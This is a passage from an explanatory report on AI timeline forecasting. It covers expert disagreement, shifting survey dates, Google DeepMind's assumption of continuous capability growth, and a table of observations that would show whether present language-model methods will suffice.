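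Individual experts are also uncertain. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier study of the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts settled every disagreement, they would still give a wide range of dates.

None of these dates has been stable. Shah and colleagues report that in a large 2022 survey, AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and judged none of the groups especially reliable.

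### How safety planning uses the distinction

Google DeepMind's plan for making AGI safe depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect general AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, data and research effort. This assumption lets them test safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI.

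The assumption is about inputs, not calendar time. If inputs grow fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years. If automated research made them grow a hundredfold a year, the same smooth progress would take one year. The plan therefore relies on AI to speed up safety research as well.

#### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues first argue that large jumps are rare in other technologies. They add that when thousands of people work on many parts of a problem, a leap in one part rarely advances the whole, because the other parts hold it back.

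Their direct evidence comes from test scores. One study predicted combined scores to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold. Another predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute of the model it was predicting. An error of 20 points is large for safety purposes because it could be the difference between a model that usually fails at a dangerous task and one that usually succeeds.

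Performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from chance to over 90 per cent in one step and found only a few. One was GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems, but training compute had grown more than tenfold in that step, so intermediate models might have shown a gradual rise.

They can tolerate a sudden gain if it meets three conditions:

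- It is not too large: the model doesn't go from incapable to reliable in one step.
- Such gains are not too frequent, so developers can afford to deal with each one.
- It is not too general, so the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

#### The exceptions

The main exception is a change of paradigm, which Shah and colleagues say would force them to reconsider their whole approach. If present methods stopped improving instead, the approach would lose relevance but do little harm, because the dangerous systems would not arrive. A paradigm change would therefore be worse for safety planners than stalled progress, though either would prove trend forecasters wrong.

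Their definition of the present paradigm covers any approach that uses large amounts of computing and data for learning and search. It is broad enough to include LeCun's alternative to language models. Their examples of a paradigm change are systems that barely learn and computer simulations of particular human minds.

If the paradigm is defined broadly, it is more likely to continue, but progress within it is less likely to be smooth. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different way of training could stay within the paradigm and still produce a jump, though they consider this unlikely. They also worry that someone outside the company could find a way to get much more out of a model already in public use. Their evidence of smooth progress comes from systems built on existing methods, so it is weak evidence of how the first systems built on a different method would behave.

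An existing approach can also overcome limits that seem to require a new one. In a late note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had done unexpectedly well on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He suggested that giving models more computing power while they work on a problem may help overcome earlier limits. He also cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 would perform on open-ended work.

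### Observations that should change the classification

How much an observation changes S depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in the other. A result that is twice as likely if present methods suffice as if they don't doubles the odds that they do, which raises S from 0.6 to 0.75 and the ten-year total from 49 to 57 per cent. A result that is half as likely lowers S from 0.6 to 0.43 and the total from 49 to 41 per cent.

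Some impressive results barely change S because both sides expect them. Redwood Research predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that take people years or even decades. It still thought AI research was unlikely to be fully automated by the end of 2028. Success at such tasks is therefore weak evidence that present methods will suffice for everything else.

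A move towards "revolutionary" can make the expected date later or earlier. If developers learned for certain that present methods would fail, and had no replacement, the total probability of arrival within ten years in the worked example would drop to 18 per cent. If researchers found the right new approach the next day, and could develop it within five years, arrival within ten years would be certain. A forecaster should therefore record separately whether present methods look inadequate and whether a working alternative exists.

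The observations below apply to a prediction that AI will be able to do almost any intellectual job, where the technology family is language models.

| Observation | Move towards | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Success on long, hard-to-check work stays flat for two years while developers keep adding computing power | Revolutionary | Whether the test can still register improvement |
| Large training runs repeatedly fall short of what smaller ones predicted | Revolutionary | Whether the cause is a shortage of good data that developers can fix |
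| A leading developer moves most of its researchers and chips to a different kind of system | Revolutionary | Whether it wants greater ability or only lower costs |
| Independent groups confirm that a different kind of system gains more from each increase in computing power | Revolutionary, with an earlier date | Whether the advantage lasts beyond small models |
| Several trend-based forecasts pass their dates without success | Revolutionary | Whether laws, pauses or shortages slowed development |
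| Success on ordinary work rises as fast as success on tidy tests | Evolutionary | Whether people have started giving AI easier work |
| A better-trained language model passes a new test that sceptics designed to expose a basic limit | Evolutionary | Whether developers trained it on very similar problems |
| A language model learns a job over several months and retains what it learns | Evolutionary | Whether it can use the knowledge in unfamiliar situations |
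| Language models choose research questions that outside experts find valuable | Evolutionary | Whether people discarded the bad choices first |
| Developers add a rival approach's main idea to a language model and get the same benefit | Evolutionary | Whether the language model still does most of the work |
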